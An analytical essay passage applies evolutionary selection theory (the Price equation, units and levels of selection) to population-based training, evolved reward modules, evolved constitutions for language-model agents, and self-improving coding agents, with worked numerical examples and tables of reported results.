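| Game | No copying | Hyperparameters only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Watermaze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe colour | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
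| Random-goal maze | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Copying both weights and hyperparameters raised the score by about 22 percent compared with no copying, averaged over the four games. Copying only the weights raised it by about 5 percent, and copying only the hyperparameters lowered it by about 23 percent. The results vary a lot between games and have no error margins, so the small gain from copying weights alone may not be real. But copying both was the only version that scored higher than no copying in every game.

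A likely reason is that a good learning rate depends on the state of the network. A rate that suits a strong network late in training may be wrong for a weak one with more left to learn. If so, the advantage comes from the combination of weights and hyperparameters, and the whole checkpoint is a better candidate for the replicator than either part.

Xu and colleagues found something similar with language models. On a mixture of mathematics, science, programming and other tasks, eight models that trained separately averaged 49.3 percent. When the program altered the settings of weak models but never copied anything, the average was 52.2 percent. Full PBT reached 60.6 percent, and a repeat with a different random seed reached 59.8 percent.

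They also trained eight new models from scratch with the typical settings of the final PBT population. These models did better than models with the original settings but worse than the PBT population, so finding good settings was only part of PBT's benefit.

The strongest evidence that weights matter comes from a puzzle benchmark, in a version where all the models started with badly chosen settings. Models that trained separately averaged 40.9 percent over the last fifth of training. Copying models without altering their settings raised the average to 70.1 percent. All eight models had the same settings throughout, so a copied model could pass on an advantage only through its weights and optimiser state. Altering the settings as well raised the average to 76.4 percent. When the models started with well-chosen settings, copying raised the average only from 75.4 to 77.7 percent, and altering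 the settings added nothing.

### Inheriting what the parent learned

People call PBT Lamarckian because the copies start with everything their parent has learned. The program could instead pass on only a network's design or its starting weights, so that each offspring learns from the beginning. Suppose an agent starts with a return of 10 and reaches 50 by training. Its offspring start at 50 under PBT but at 10 under the alternative, although those starting at 10 may learn faster than other agents if the program has selected for good starting weights.

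This makes no difference to whether selection occurs. Lewontin's conditions require offspring to resemble their parents, however the parents came by their traits.

How we interpret a rising score depends on whether newborn agents inherit what their ancestors learned. If every generation learns from scratch and newborns still score higher than earlier newborns did, the rise can't come from their ancestors' accumulated learning, so selection is a plausible explanation. Under population based training (PBT), newborns score higher each round even if the program copies agents at random, because they inherit more training.

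Lamarckian inheritance also passes on mistakes. If a network trains itself into a state from which it hardly improves, its copies start in the same state. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) deals with this by weakening inheritance when progress stalls. The program shrinks the weights of half the population and adds random noise to them, and it gives the other half new weights. Training then resumes with a longer interval between rounds of copying.

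To choose new starting hyperparameters, their program scores each earlier starting configuration by the best result that any descendant of the networks trained with it achieved. It fits a statistical model to these scores, uses the model to choose configurations for half of the new population, and draws the rest at random. At this step only the weights have descendants; a successful configuration influences later ones without being copied, much as the temporary copies do in evolution strategies.

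### One round in numbers

Suppose four agents score 10, 20, 30 and 40, for a mean of 25. The program deletes the weakest and copies the strongest, so the four agents leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 copies. The new population starts with scores of 20, 30, 40 and 40, for a mean of 32.5. Training then adds 5 to each score, which raises the mean to 37.5.

The Price equation splits the total gain of 12.5 into two parts. With $\bar{w} = 1$, the covariance term is

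$$\frac{0 \times 10 + 1 \times 20 + 1 \times 30 + 2 \times 40}{4} - 25 = 7.5$$

and the transmission change is 5. Copying by score contributes 7.5, and learning contributes 5.

If the program instead chose at random which agent to delete and which of the others to copy, each agent would leave one copy on average. The expected covariance would be 0, and learning would still add 5. But a single random round can look like selection, because one of the 12 equally likely choices is to delete the weakest agent and copy the strongest. The contributions from these choices range from −7.5 to 7.5.

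Selection weakens as the agents become more alike. The table continues the example, and each step still replaces one of the weakest agents with a copy of one of the strongest.

| Round | Scores before copying | From selection | From learning | Scores after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 7.5 | 5 | 25, 35, 45, 45 |
| 2 | 25, 35, 45, 45 | 5 | 5 | 40, 50, 50, 50 |
| 3 | 40, 50, 50, 50 | 2.5 | 5 | 55, 55, 55, 55 |
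| 4 | 55, 55, 55, 55 | 0 | 5 | 60, 60, 60, 60 |

After three rounds, selection has added 15 to the mean, but the best agent scores 55, the same as it would have without copying. When every agent learns at the same rate, copying only brings the others up to the level of the best. It can improve the best agent only if the copies diverge, so that one of them does better than a single agent would have from the same starting point.

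### Measuring selection from a training log

The same calculation works for a real run if the log contains enough information:

1. For every agent, record which checkpoint it came from and when. An agent that kept its slot is its own parent.
2. Measure the trait of interest in all the potential parents just before copying, using episodes that did not influence which agents the program copied.
3. Measure it again in the offspring just before the next round of copying.
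4. Regress the offspring's values on their parents' values to get the heritability.
5. Compute the covariance term and the transmission change for each round.
6. Repeat the run with copying that ignores the scores.

In the worked round, the heritability is 1, because training raised every score by the same amount.

In the system of Xu and colleagues, a replacement model can have two parents. It gets all its weights from the donor, but each of its settings is equally likely to come from the donor or from the model it replaced. The donor can also be an old checkpoint, so a parent may come from much earlier in the run. A researcher has to measure that checkpoint, because the model now in its slot may behave differently.

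*Computational Complexity of Observing Evolution in Artificial-Life Forms* (Misra, 2018) sets out a formal method for finding individuals, reproduction and selection in the recorded states of a simulation. In many simulations it is unclear what the individuals are, but in PBT the code defines them. Misra also points out that what an observer can find depends on how often the states are recorded. If a PBT log saved only each slot's contents, once an hour, an agent's replacement between two records could look like a burst of learning.

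The last step in the list adapts an idea from Bedau, a philosopher who works on artificial life. He compares an evolving system with a neutral "shadow" that differs only in that reproduction is random, to find out how much of the system's activity comes from adaptation. A shadow of a PBT run would start from the same checkpoints, make the same number of replacements at the same times, and change the hyperparameters in the same kinds of ways, but it would choose donors and recipients at random. Running several shadows would show how large the covariance term tends to get by chance.

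Jaderberg and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both used a different control, a run without copying. It shows whether PBT as a whole is worth using. But it removes every effect of copying at once, including effects unrelated to choosing good agents, such as making the population more uniform.

The difference in final scores between a run and its shadow includes both the covariance term and the effect of selection on what the agents go on to learn. Suppose the strongest agent in the worked round was near its limit, so that it and any copies of it gained only 1 each from training, while the other agents gained 7 each. The average gain from learning would be 4 under copying by score and 5.5 under random copying. Selection would add 7.5 directly but reduce learning by 1.5, so the average final scores would differ by 6.

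The shadow also helps avoid mistaking shared ancestry for proof that one line was superior. In both of the family trees that Jaderberg and colleagues drew, every final agent descended from one initial agent. They point out that this is partly a consequence of copying itself. Once a founder's line dies out, it can't return, so the number of surviving lines can fall but not rise.

If donors and recipients are chosen at random, all $N$ slots hold descendants of a single founder after $(N-1)^2$ replacements on average, or 49 for eight agents. Xu and colleagues report 82 replacements in one run with eight models. The formula is only a rough guide here because they used old checkpoints, but a population like that could easily end up with one common ancestor even if scores had no effect on which models were copied or replaced.

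### Lucky scores

An agent can be lucky in training or in testing. If it finds a hidden route by chance during training and learns to use it, its copies inherit that knowledge in their weights. Jaderberg and colleagues count this as one of the main benefits of PBT, since one agent's lucky discovery soon reaches the others. If an agent is lucky only in getting easy test episodes, its copies gain nothing from that luck.

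Suppose the four agents in the worked round were equally good, with a true average of 25, and scored 10, 20, 30 and 40 by luck. The covariance between score and number of copies would still be 7.5. When the program tested the copies again, they would average 25 before any further training, so the transmission change would include −7.5. The log procedure therefore measures the parents on separate episodes, where the expected covariance would be zero.

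Xu and colleagues try to avoid copying on the basis of luck. Their program replaces a model only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best model by more than the standard deviation of the scores or 5 percent of the best score, whichever is larger. If a model in that quarter trails by a smaller but still noticeable gap, the program changes its settings and keeps its weights.

Even this rule can be too lenient. The test has 229 puzzles, and the program samples two answers to each. If every answer had an independent 80 percent chance of being correct, the standard deviation of a model's score would be about 1.9 percentage points. Among eight equally good models, the best would then typically beat the worst by about five points, but replacement would require a gap of only about four. The real noise is probably smaller, because a model gets some puzzles right or wrong almost every time,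 but some replacements are probably still due to luck.

Unequal computing time can also distort the comparison. A model with small batches finishes its updates sooner, and a slow model may look weak only because it has trained less. Xu and colleagues therefore compare models after equal running time.

### Settings that spread with good weights

Copying a whole checkpoint lets useless settings spread along with good weights. The language models of Xu and colleagues may be an example. Their program can switch a model between two training methods, GSPO and RLOO. Under GSPO, two clipping bounds limit how far each update can move the model. Under RLOO, these bounds have no effect, but they stay in the model's configuration and the program can still copy them.

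In the run that started with poor settings, six of the eight models ended up using RLOO, and the median upper clipping bound roughly doubled, from 0.002 to 0.0042. A high bound can't be the reason a model using RLOO does well. The final values don't show whether the bound spread with good weights, rose through random alterations, or helped earlier, when more of the models used GSPO.

Mixing the hyperparameters of two models makes hitchhiking harder. Each hyperparameter has an even chance of coming from the donor, so the chance that it follows the weights through three replacements in a row is one in eight. The scheme of Jaderberg and colleagues copies all the hyperparameters together, so a useless value can stay with its weights for much longer, though with small changes along the way.

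To test for hitchhiking, a researcher could reset the suspect setting in a random half of the new copies and count how many descendants each half leaves. If the setting is useless, the two halves should leave the same number on average.

Some settings affect which models are copied without affecting how they train. Xu and colleagues let their program change the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, in tests but not in training. A change in temperature could therefore raise a model's score, and the number of copies made of it, without improving what it had learned. In the run with poor initial settings, the median temperature fell from 0.1 to about 0.06. On the mixed tasks, fixing the temperature lowered the average result only slightly, to 58.6 percent, so temperature changes can't account for most of the gain from PBT.

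### Keeping the best checkpoint of one run

Researchers often save checkpoints throughout a single training run, test them all and keep the best. This also uses scores to choose among checkpoints, but it only filters them, and they are just successive stages of one agent.

Training can also restart from the best checkpoint. Xu and colleagues allow this within PBT, where the program can replace a failing model with an earlier checkpoint of the same model. A researcher who repeatedly returned to the best checkpoint would create several branches from the same point and continue from the most successful one. This would be selection, although it would happen one branch at a time.

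The philosophers Elliott Sober and Karen Neander disagreed about how much selection explains. Arthur describes this as a debate between a "negative" and a "positive" view. But they agreed that cumulative selection is the basic mechanism when adaptations arise from random variation. The best-checkpoint rule, which isn't cumulative, explains why a researcher ended up with this checkpoint instead of a worse one, while training explains how the checkpoint came to be good. In PBT, earlier copying also helps explain how the checkpoint came to be good, because it determined which weights later training started from.

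Replacing weak agents with copies of strong ones during training doesn't always work better than training agents separately and keeping the best. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) trained populations of 32 agents to control simulated robots. In ordinary population-based training (PBT), the program replaced the bottom quarter with copies from the top quarter every million steps. For comparison, they trained 32 agents with different fixed hyperparameters and no copying, and reported the best agent's score. The table also includes their proposed method, which copies at several rates.

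| Task and training steps | Best of 32, no copying | PBT | Several copying rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D, 50 million | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 |
| Walker2D, 1 billion | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |
| Humanoid, 50 million | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 |
| Humanoid, 1 billion | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |

On Walker2D, PBT led early but then hardly improved, while the best uncopied agent more than doubled its score. Doulazmi and colleagues give two reasons. Lowering the learning rate often produces a quick gain, so PBT favours agents with low learning rates even though they explore less and may miss better solutions. Repeated copying also fills the population with similar agents, as in the worked example.

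To separate these causes, they gave all the agents the same fixed hyperparameters and copied only weights. On Walker2D and another task, HalfCheetah, PBT now did better than 32 agents that were never copied. Because the hyperparameters didn't differ, this is good evidence that copying can contribute something that filtering alone can't. But PBT still fell behind on other tasks, which they attribute to the loss of diversity.

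Their own method divides the population into four groups that copy every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. When an agent moves from a faster group to a slower one, the method copies its weights but not its hyperparameters, because a learning rate that works well over a short interval may do badly over a long one. Weights and hyperparameters are therefore separate replicators when an agent moves to a slower group, but a single replicator when it moves to a faster one.

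### Leagues of frozen opponents

Some systems for competitive games keep old policies as opponents. The best known is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for StarCraft II, which Xu and colleagues list among the successes of PBT. Its league contained learning agents and frozen earlier versions of them. How often a learning agent played each opponent depended partly on how often it lost to that opponent. Policy-space response oracles, a more general method, keeps a store of policies and calculates how often to use each one as an opponent. It then trains a new policy against that mixture and adds it to the store.

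In such systems, a policy can become more common as an opponent without leaving any descendants. Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors and the store contains only a policy that always plays rock. A new policy trained against it learns to play paper. Paper beats rock, so the best mixture of the two is all paper, and rock's share falls from 1 to 0. The next policy learns to play scissors. The best mixture of all three gives each a third, so rock's share rises again. Rock can return because its file stayed in the store unchanged, whereas a variant whose share fell to zero in a population under selection would be extinct.

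Frozen policies are closer to an environment than to a population. They affect how the learner develops, as predators affect how a prey species evolves, but losing a match doesn't remove them from their slots or prevent them from having offspring.

Leagues involve some copying, because a frozen opponent is a snapshot of a learner. The snapshot and the learner are separate descendants of the same checkpoint, but only the learner continues to change. If the program takes snapshots on a fixed schedule, a higher score doesn't lead to more copies of an agent.

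AlphaStar also had exploiters, agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. The program periodically reset them to a network that had learned from human games. That network had many descendants because the designers chose it as the starting point, not because it had outscored its rivals in the league.

A league would select among its stored policies if new learners started from those policies' weights and more of them started from the more successful policies. The log procedure can detect this if the parentage record lists the checkpoint each learner started from but not the opponents it trained against.

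## Can part of an agent, such as its reward module, be selected separately?

Population-based training usually copies a checkpoint as a whole, so a useless setting can spread along with good weights. Sexual reproduction separates genes that would otherwise be inherited together. It puts the same gene into many different bodies, and a gene that helps in most of them spreads regardless of which other genes those bodies carry. A training program can similarly select one part of an agent if it copies that part independently of the rest.

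To be a unit of selection in its own right, a part needs:

- variants of its own, so that one version can spread at the expense of another;
- copying events of its own, in which the program copies the part and leaves the rest of the agent alone;
- effects that aren't tied to one partner, so that a version that does well with some policies tends to do well with others.

The last of these is a matter of degree. Suppose reward module A scores 60 with policy 1 and 40 with policy 2, while module B scores 50 and 30. A is better by 10 with either policy, so it will spread however the program pairs them. Now suppose A scores 60 with policy 1 and 30 with policy 2, and B does the reverse. If the policies are equally common, both modules average 45 and neither has an advantage. If policy 1 makes up 80 percent of the population, A averages 54 and B 36, but A's lead lasts only as long as policy 1 stays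 more common than policy 2. The successful combinations are A with policy 1 and B with policy 2, and a program that copied the parts separately would keep breaking them up.

### A reward module with 14 weights

A 2018 experiment by Wang and colleagues, presented at a conference in 2019, is the best-known attempt to give part of a learning agent its own line of descent. They used two games, each with five players drawn from 50 policies. One was the orchard game, which they call Harvest. In the other, Cleanup, apples grow in a field at a rate that depends on how clean a separate body of water is. Waste builds up in the water, and above a certain level no apples grow. Each episode starts above that level, so somebody has to leave the field and clean before anyone can eat. Cleaning earns no reward, and the resulting apples go to whoever is in the field.

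In both games, a player can also tag another. This costs the tagger 1 point and the target 50, so players can punish freeloaders.

The reward module is a tiny neural network that turns the recent rewards of all five players into an extra reward for one of them:

$$u_i = \mathbf{v}^{\mathrm{T}}\sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{T}}\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b})$$

Here $\mathbf{f}_i$ contains five numbers, one per player, with player $i$'s own first. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero. The network has two hidden units, so $\mathbf{W}$ contains ten weights and $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ contain two each. In the main version, each player's number is a running total of its rewards that shrinks by 2.5 percent per step, so an apple counts for about half as much after 27 steps.

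The policy learns from the sum of the ordinary reward and $u_i$. Suppose again that an agent can pick the last apple in a patch, and that leaving it would bring the team two apples in total, shared equally. The agent gets 1 for picking it and 0.4 for leaving it. If a module adds half of what the teammates receive, leaving the apple becomes worth 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.2, so ordinary learning will now favour leaving it.

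The reward module stays fixed while the agent learns, like a hyperparameter. The program changes it only when copying it, by raising or lowering some of its weights by 0.1, so the module is a good candidate for a replicator.

### Four arrangements

Wang and colleagues compared agents without reward modules, agents with a module each, and teams that shared one. They also varied how agents were matched to play. Under random matching, any five agents could play together. Under assortative matching, the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar rankings.

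| Reward module | Matching | Return that decides which modules spread | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | either kind | – | 0 | about 400 |
| One per agent | random | the agent's own | no better | moderately better |
| One per agent | assortative | the agent's own | very high | very high |
| One per team | random | the team's total | very high | very high |

The figures are team totals per episode. A total of 0 in Cleanup means the agents never learned to keep the water clean enough to benefit from it. Teams with a shared module did about as well as both teams under assortative matching and agents from earlier work with a hand-designed dislike of inequality.

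The example of the last apple shows why giving each agent its own module fails under random matching. Suppose each of the five players finds one such apple. A generous module makes its agent leave the apple, which gives the agent 0.4 instead of 1. Under random matching, generous and selfish agents have equally generous teammates on average, so the generous ones score 0.6 less on average and the program copies the selfish ones. If generous agents play only with one another, each receives 0.4 from each of the five apples, or 2 in total, while members of selfish teams get 1 each, so an agent benefits from being generous.

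Assortative matching is close to what Dawkins called a green beard, a gene that gives its bearers a visible sign and makes them help others who have the sign. The matching depends on an honest signal, which the program supplied. In Cleanup, the signal was the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, it was how far the agent's return fell below the average of all the players. This measure is cruder, because an agent that merely plays badly also ranks as cooperative.

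Without reward modules, assortative teams did no better than random ones. A likely reason is that each policy kept learning from the apples it collected itself, so any restraint it inherited soon disappeared. The module preserved a tendency to cooperate long enough for the program to copy it.

The totals count apples minus the penalties for tagging, so they don't measure restraint alone. In Harvest, agents with individual reward modules tagged one another more than agents with a shared module did. Each hit subtracts 50 points, which explains part of the gap between their totals.

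In a variant, the module responded to what each player expected to receive in future. This worked less well and less reliably, probably because the module was of little use until the agents had learned to predict well.

### What the program selected in the shared design

In the shared design, the program kept one population of policies and another of reward modules. For each episode, it drew five policies and one module, which all five players shared. Afterwards it credited each policy with its own return and the module with the team's total. It then copied policies only over other policies, and modules only over other modules.

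The module thus has its own variants and is copied separately. Its score is an average over a long series of episodes with different policies, which Wang and colleagues say keeps modules from becoming too specialized to particular policies. That is plausible, but none of the four arrangements isolates this effect, because the only modules with their own population were also the only shared ones.

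The modules that evolved provide better evidence of selection. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights ended up close to zero, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for an agent to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both output weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because an agent there also has to respond when others take too much. Learning could have produced this difference in policy weights, but only selection or drift could have produced it in module weights. Repeating the runs could show which of the two was responsible.

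A weakness of the pairing scheme is that a module's score can benefit from behavior that policies learned under a rival module. With 500 games of five players and 50 policies, each policy plays in about 50 games at once, possibly under different modules. If learning under a generous module makes a policy leave apples alone, the policy will also leave them alone in games that have a rival module, which raises the rival's score. A module gets ahead of its rivals only to the extent that policies behave differently when they play under it. They can do so because each policy receives its latest internal reward as an input. To measure the effect, a researcher could freeze the policies, swap the modules between teams and compare the teams' returns.

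Copying modules by the team's total return may matter less than giving all five players the same module. When they share a module, the return of one player chosen at random is on average a fifth of the team's total, so ranking modules by that player's return would give the same order on average, though with more noise. Sharing the module changes the outcome because every player who benefits from its effects also carries it.

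*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) builds this idea into the reward. It describes agents with short genotypes, such as 1111 and 1110. Each agent's reward includes the other player's reward, weighted by the fraction of positions that match, here three out of four. In the apple example, an agent that leaves its apple loses 0.6, while its four teammates gain a total of 1.6. Leaving the apple is worthwhile if the agent gives each teammate's reward a weight of more than 0.375. With a weight of 0.75, the agent has a net gain of 0.6. Players that share a reward module match completely for that module.

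Giving each agent its own module, but still copying modules by the team's total, would help to separate the causes. A generous module should still spread, because leaving the apple raises the total from 1 to 2, but it would spread more slowly because four other modules would also affect the score. If it failed to spread, sharing a module would be essential in practice.

### Plasmids, slime moulds and social norms

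In the usual form of multi-level selection, individuals belong to groups, and selection acts both among the individuals in a group and among the groups. Wang and colleagues describe policies as the lower-level units and reward modules as the higher-level ones. They call their design "not the prototypical case" because policies constantly switch from one reward module to another.

A policy and a reward module are parts of the same agent, so the policy is not a member of the module in the way a deer is a member of a herd. The module counts as higher-level only because the program gives it to a whole team and scores it by the team's return.

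Wang and colleagues offer some biological comparisons. Certain free-living microorganisms, such as slime moulds, come together to form a stalk that spreads their spores. They resemble the temporary teams, but they don't receive a common part from outside. A closer match is plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria can pick up from their surroundings or from one another. Some plasmids make their hosts cooperate, and like a reward module, a plasmid can spread separately from the rest of the genome. But a bacterium's offspring usually inherit its plasmids, so plasmids also spread when their hosts reproduce, whereas a shared reward module isn't copied along with a policy that has played under it.

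Their other comparison is with a cultural norm, which can spread because groups that follow it do well, however many children particular followers have. This comparison fits best because a norm applies to everyone in the group at once and people can adopt it without replacing anyone.

In the shared design, the program selects modules through their effects on teams. This description is more accurate than "team selection", even though the team's total determines which modules the program copies. The team is the interactor in Hull's terms, but it has no offspring. When the episode ends, the five policies move to other games, and only the module's updated score remains. On Godfrey-Smith's view, the modules form a Darwinian population and the teams don't.

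Modules also don't compete within a team, because all the players have the same one. This removes the usual obstacle to cooperation, which is that selfish members do better than their teammates. Policies still face that obstacle because the program copies them according to their individual returns. A policy that takes slightly more than its teammates is copied more often, even while its reward module pushes it to hold back. The high totals show that this push was strong enough to maintain cooperation in these games.

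### Written rules as the shared part

Recent work with language models makes the comparison with norms almost literal. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) placed six language-model agents on a small grid and gave them a shared "constitution", a prioritized list of written rules. The agents had 40 turns to gather wood, stone and gems for two building projects. Every ten turns, the program eliminated the agent that had contributed least, which gave each agent a reason to sabotage the others.

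The weights of the model stayed fixed, and only the rules evolved. The program kept three populations of ten constitutions, and a language model wrote new versions by revising earlier ones, mostly the best. Every five rounds, the best fifth of each population moved to the neighbouring ones. The score belonged to the whole society:

$$S = 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C$$

with a minimum of zero, where $P$ is progress on the projects, $V$ the share of agents that survive and $C$ the frequency of aggressive acts.

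The best evolved constitution scored an average of 0.556 over ten runs, compared with 0.249 for rules to be helpful, harmless and honest and 0.332 for rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for the task. Four of the six agents were always eliminated, so survival was the same under all three. The gain came almost entirely from productivity, which was 91 percent under the evolved rules and 30 percent under the helpful, harmless and honest ones. The most useful rule was to deposit resources at once. Agents also talked far less, with social actions falling from 62.2 percent of the total to 0.9 percent.

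A constitution has its own variants and copying events, and all players share it, as they do the reward module. But all six agents ran on the same language model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rules would work with other partners. Luck also had some influence, because the program judged each constitution on only two runs. The best score during the search was 0.577, slightly above the average Kumar and colleagues found over ten runs.

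Sharing a part makes agents cooperate with outsiders only if the score used to select that part rewards such cooperation. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) describes a contest between two factions, each with its own constitution that all its members share. Depending on the experiment, the program favours constitutions by the faction's own score, by its lead over the opposing faction, or by how badly the opponents do. Suppose one constitution brings both factions 0.6, while another brings its own faction 0.4 and the opponents 0.1. The first constitution wins on the faction's own score, by 0.6 to 0.4, but loses on the lead, by 0 to 0.3.

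*Internal vs. External* (2026) compares evolved constitutions with ones that the agents amend by proposing and voting on changes. Both kinds start blank. A society that amends its only constitution has no rival constitutions that could leave fewer copies, so the amendment process looks more like learning than selection, even if the proposals compete for votes.

### Rewards that travel with the policy

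An agent's reward can evolve without being selected separately from the agent. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag. Two teams of two each tried to take the flag from the other team's base and bring it back to their own, and the team with the most captures after five minutes won.

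Learning from wins and losses alone failed because each game provided only one result to guide thousands of actions. The game also awards points for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Each agent therefore had a table that assigned its own internal reward to each of 13 kinds of event. Gradient updates trained the policy to maximize these rewards, and population-based training adjusted the table to make the agent win.

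From time to time, the program compared an agent with another and estimated how often a team of two copies of one would beat a team of two copies of the other. It didn't have to stage this match. It gave each agent a skill rating based on ordinary games and assumed that a team's strength was the sum of its members' ratings. With the ratings on the scale used in chess, the estimate is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-2(\psi_i - \psi_j)/400}}$$

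where $\psi_i$ and $\psi_j$ are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points gives a team of two copies a 76 percent chance of winning. Adding up ratings leaves out any benefit that appears only when two copies play together, so the calculation treats the agent as a team without testing how well its copies cooperate.

When an agent lost the comparison, it received the winner's policy, reward table and hyperparameters together. The program then had a 5 percent chance of changing an inherited value by 20 percent. The reward tables therefore varied but were never copied separately. Each was part of a larger replicator, like a gene in an asexual species, so a table could spread because it was copied along with a good policy.

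The reward tables did change in a sensible direction. Early in training, agents gave themselves a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. This reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the opponents score both doubled. Agents defended their home base more often towards the end, which fits the larger penalty. Jaderberg and colleagues also found that their agents became far stronger than agents that learned from fixed, hand-tuned rewards.

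This suggests that evolved rewards were useful, but the agents with fixed rewards also differed in other ways, and it is unclear how much of the change in the tables was due to selection on the tables themselves. A researcher could find out by swapping tables between agents when the agents are copied. If agents with many different policies left more descendants after receiving a particular table than after receiving others, that table would have an effect of its own. Making these swaps a regular part of training would also mean that tables were copied separately, making them the same kind of unit as the shared reward modules.

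### Code around a fixed language model

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the part of an agent that evolves is its program code. The system started with one coding agent, which consisted of a language model and some code that let it run commands and edit files. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement, but the Darwin version tests changes instead of proving that they help.

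In each round, the system picks parents from an archive of earlier agents. A language model reads records of a parent's failed attempts at coding tasks and suggests an improvement, such as a better editing tool. The parent then makes the change to a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent and, if it can still edit code, adds it to the archive without removing the old agents.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

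$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n$ the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves 50 percent of the tasks and has no offspring is about ten times as likely to be picked as a childless one that solves 20 percent. Once it has nine offspring, the two are almost equally likely. So higher scores lead to more offspring, but a successful agent can't monopolize reproduction.

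The agents' code varies, offspring inherit it with one change, and agents with better code leave more descendants, so Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold. Agents never die, but they still compete to reproduce because the system makes only a few new ones per round. A model designs each change to fix a known weakness, so selection explains only some of the improvement.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14 to 38 percent on a sample from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. When the system kept only the latest working version, it reached 23 percent on SWE-bench and stayed at 14 percent on Polyglot. That setup has a single line of descent, so better agents can't leave more offspring than worse ones. The comparison suggests that choosing among many lines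 matters, although keeping only the latest version also removed the chance to go back after a bad change. A fairer control would keep the archive and pick parents at random.

The language model can't be selected, because every agent in the run uses the same one. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) likewise treats the code and the archive as the things that change and the language model as an outside resource. The code therefore qualifies rather easily as a separate unit, since the model it works with doesn't vary. Zhang and colleagues ran the original and evolved code with other models to see whether the code's effects depended on that particular model.

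| Tasks | Language model | Original code | Evolved code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements on both SWE-bench and Polyglot carry over to other models. The evidence is convincing for SWE-bench, where the gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was larger than the original gain. On Polyglot, the gain fell from 16.5 percentage points to just over one, or about three tasks out of 225, so the code that evolved there seems to have been useful mainly to the model it evolved with.

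An agent also uses its code to write its offspring's code, so the code affects its own inheritance. When the original agent did all the editing, the final score on SWE-bench was 39 percent instead of 50. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends this by letting agents change the procedure that proposes improvements, which was fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. But an agent that solves tasks well may be poor at improving itself, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by the pooled results of all their descendants (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026).

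In all these systems, an agent's code passes to its offspring as a whole. If one agent develops a good editing tool and another a good way of checking its work, neither improvement can spread without the rest of the code it belongs to. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with hybridization. When two agents from different lines have tried the same task and at least one has failed, the system shows the failing agent a record of the other's attempt and asks it to adapt whatever worked to its own code. With this and other changes, a fairly small Qwen model's score on Polyglot rose from 50.8 to 93.3 percent. The same code reached 96.9 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but that stronger model might have scored well without it.

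In hybridization, the failing agent writes its own version of what it has seen, and the new agent counts as a descendant of that line alone. Liu and colleagues stress that the system never moves source files from one agent to another, so despite its name, hybridization doesn't combine code from two parents. A good technique can spread this way, but no piece of code is copied independently of the agent it belongs to. If the system instead moved tools between agents as files and tracked how each one performed in different agents, the tools could become units of selection themselves.

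## Is a team selected, or only scored?

In the orchard game, a program can add up a team's return as easily as an agent's and use the team's total to decide which agents or reward modules to copy. The team's score then affects which of them spread, but the team breaks up at the end of the episode. Whether this counts as selecting teams depends on what a team's offspring would be.

### Two ways to count a team's offspring

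Biologists have used "group selection" for two processes, which differ in what a group's fitness means. It can mean the number of offspring its members leave, usually as an average per member, or the number of new groups the group produces. John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler separated the two processes in 1988, and Okasha built on the distinction in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006). Krupp points out in *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection* (2024) that most models use the average over members, although "group fitness" sounds like the reproduction of whole groups.

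The two counts can rank teams differently. Suppose the five agents of team X leave ten copies in total, which the program scatters among other teams. Team Y leaves one copy of each member, but those five copies stay together as a new team. X is fitter if we count members' copies (an average of two per member against one), but Y is fitter if we count daughter teams (one against none).

| How the program forms teams | Copies of members | Daughter teams |
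|---|---|---|
| Reshuffles agents every episode | yes, scattered over later teams | none |
| Keeps teams together, replaces members singly | yes, in the same team or others | none |
| Copies whole teams | yes, still together | yes |

When agents are reshuffled between teams, as in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, a team has no offspring of its own. Selection can still depend on teams if a team's success is measured by how many copies its members leave, because agents from high-scoring teams may leave more.

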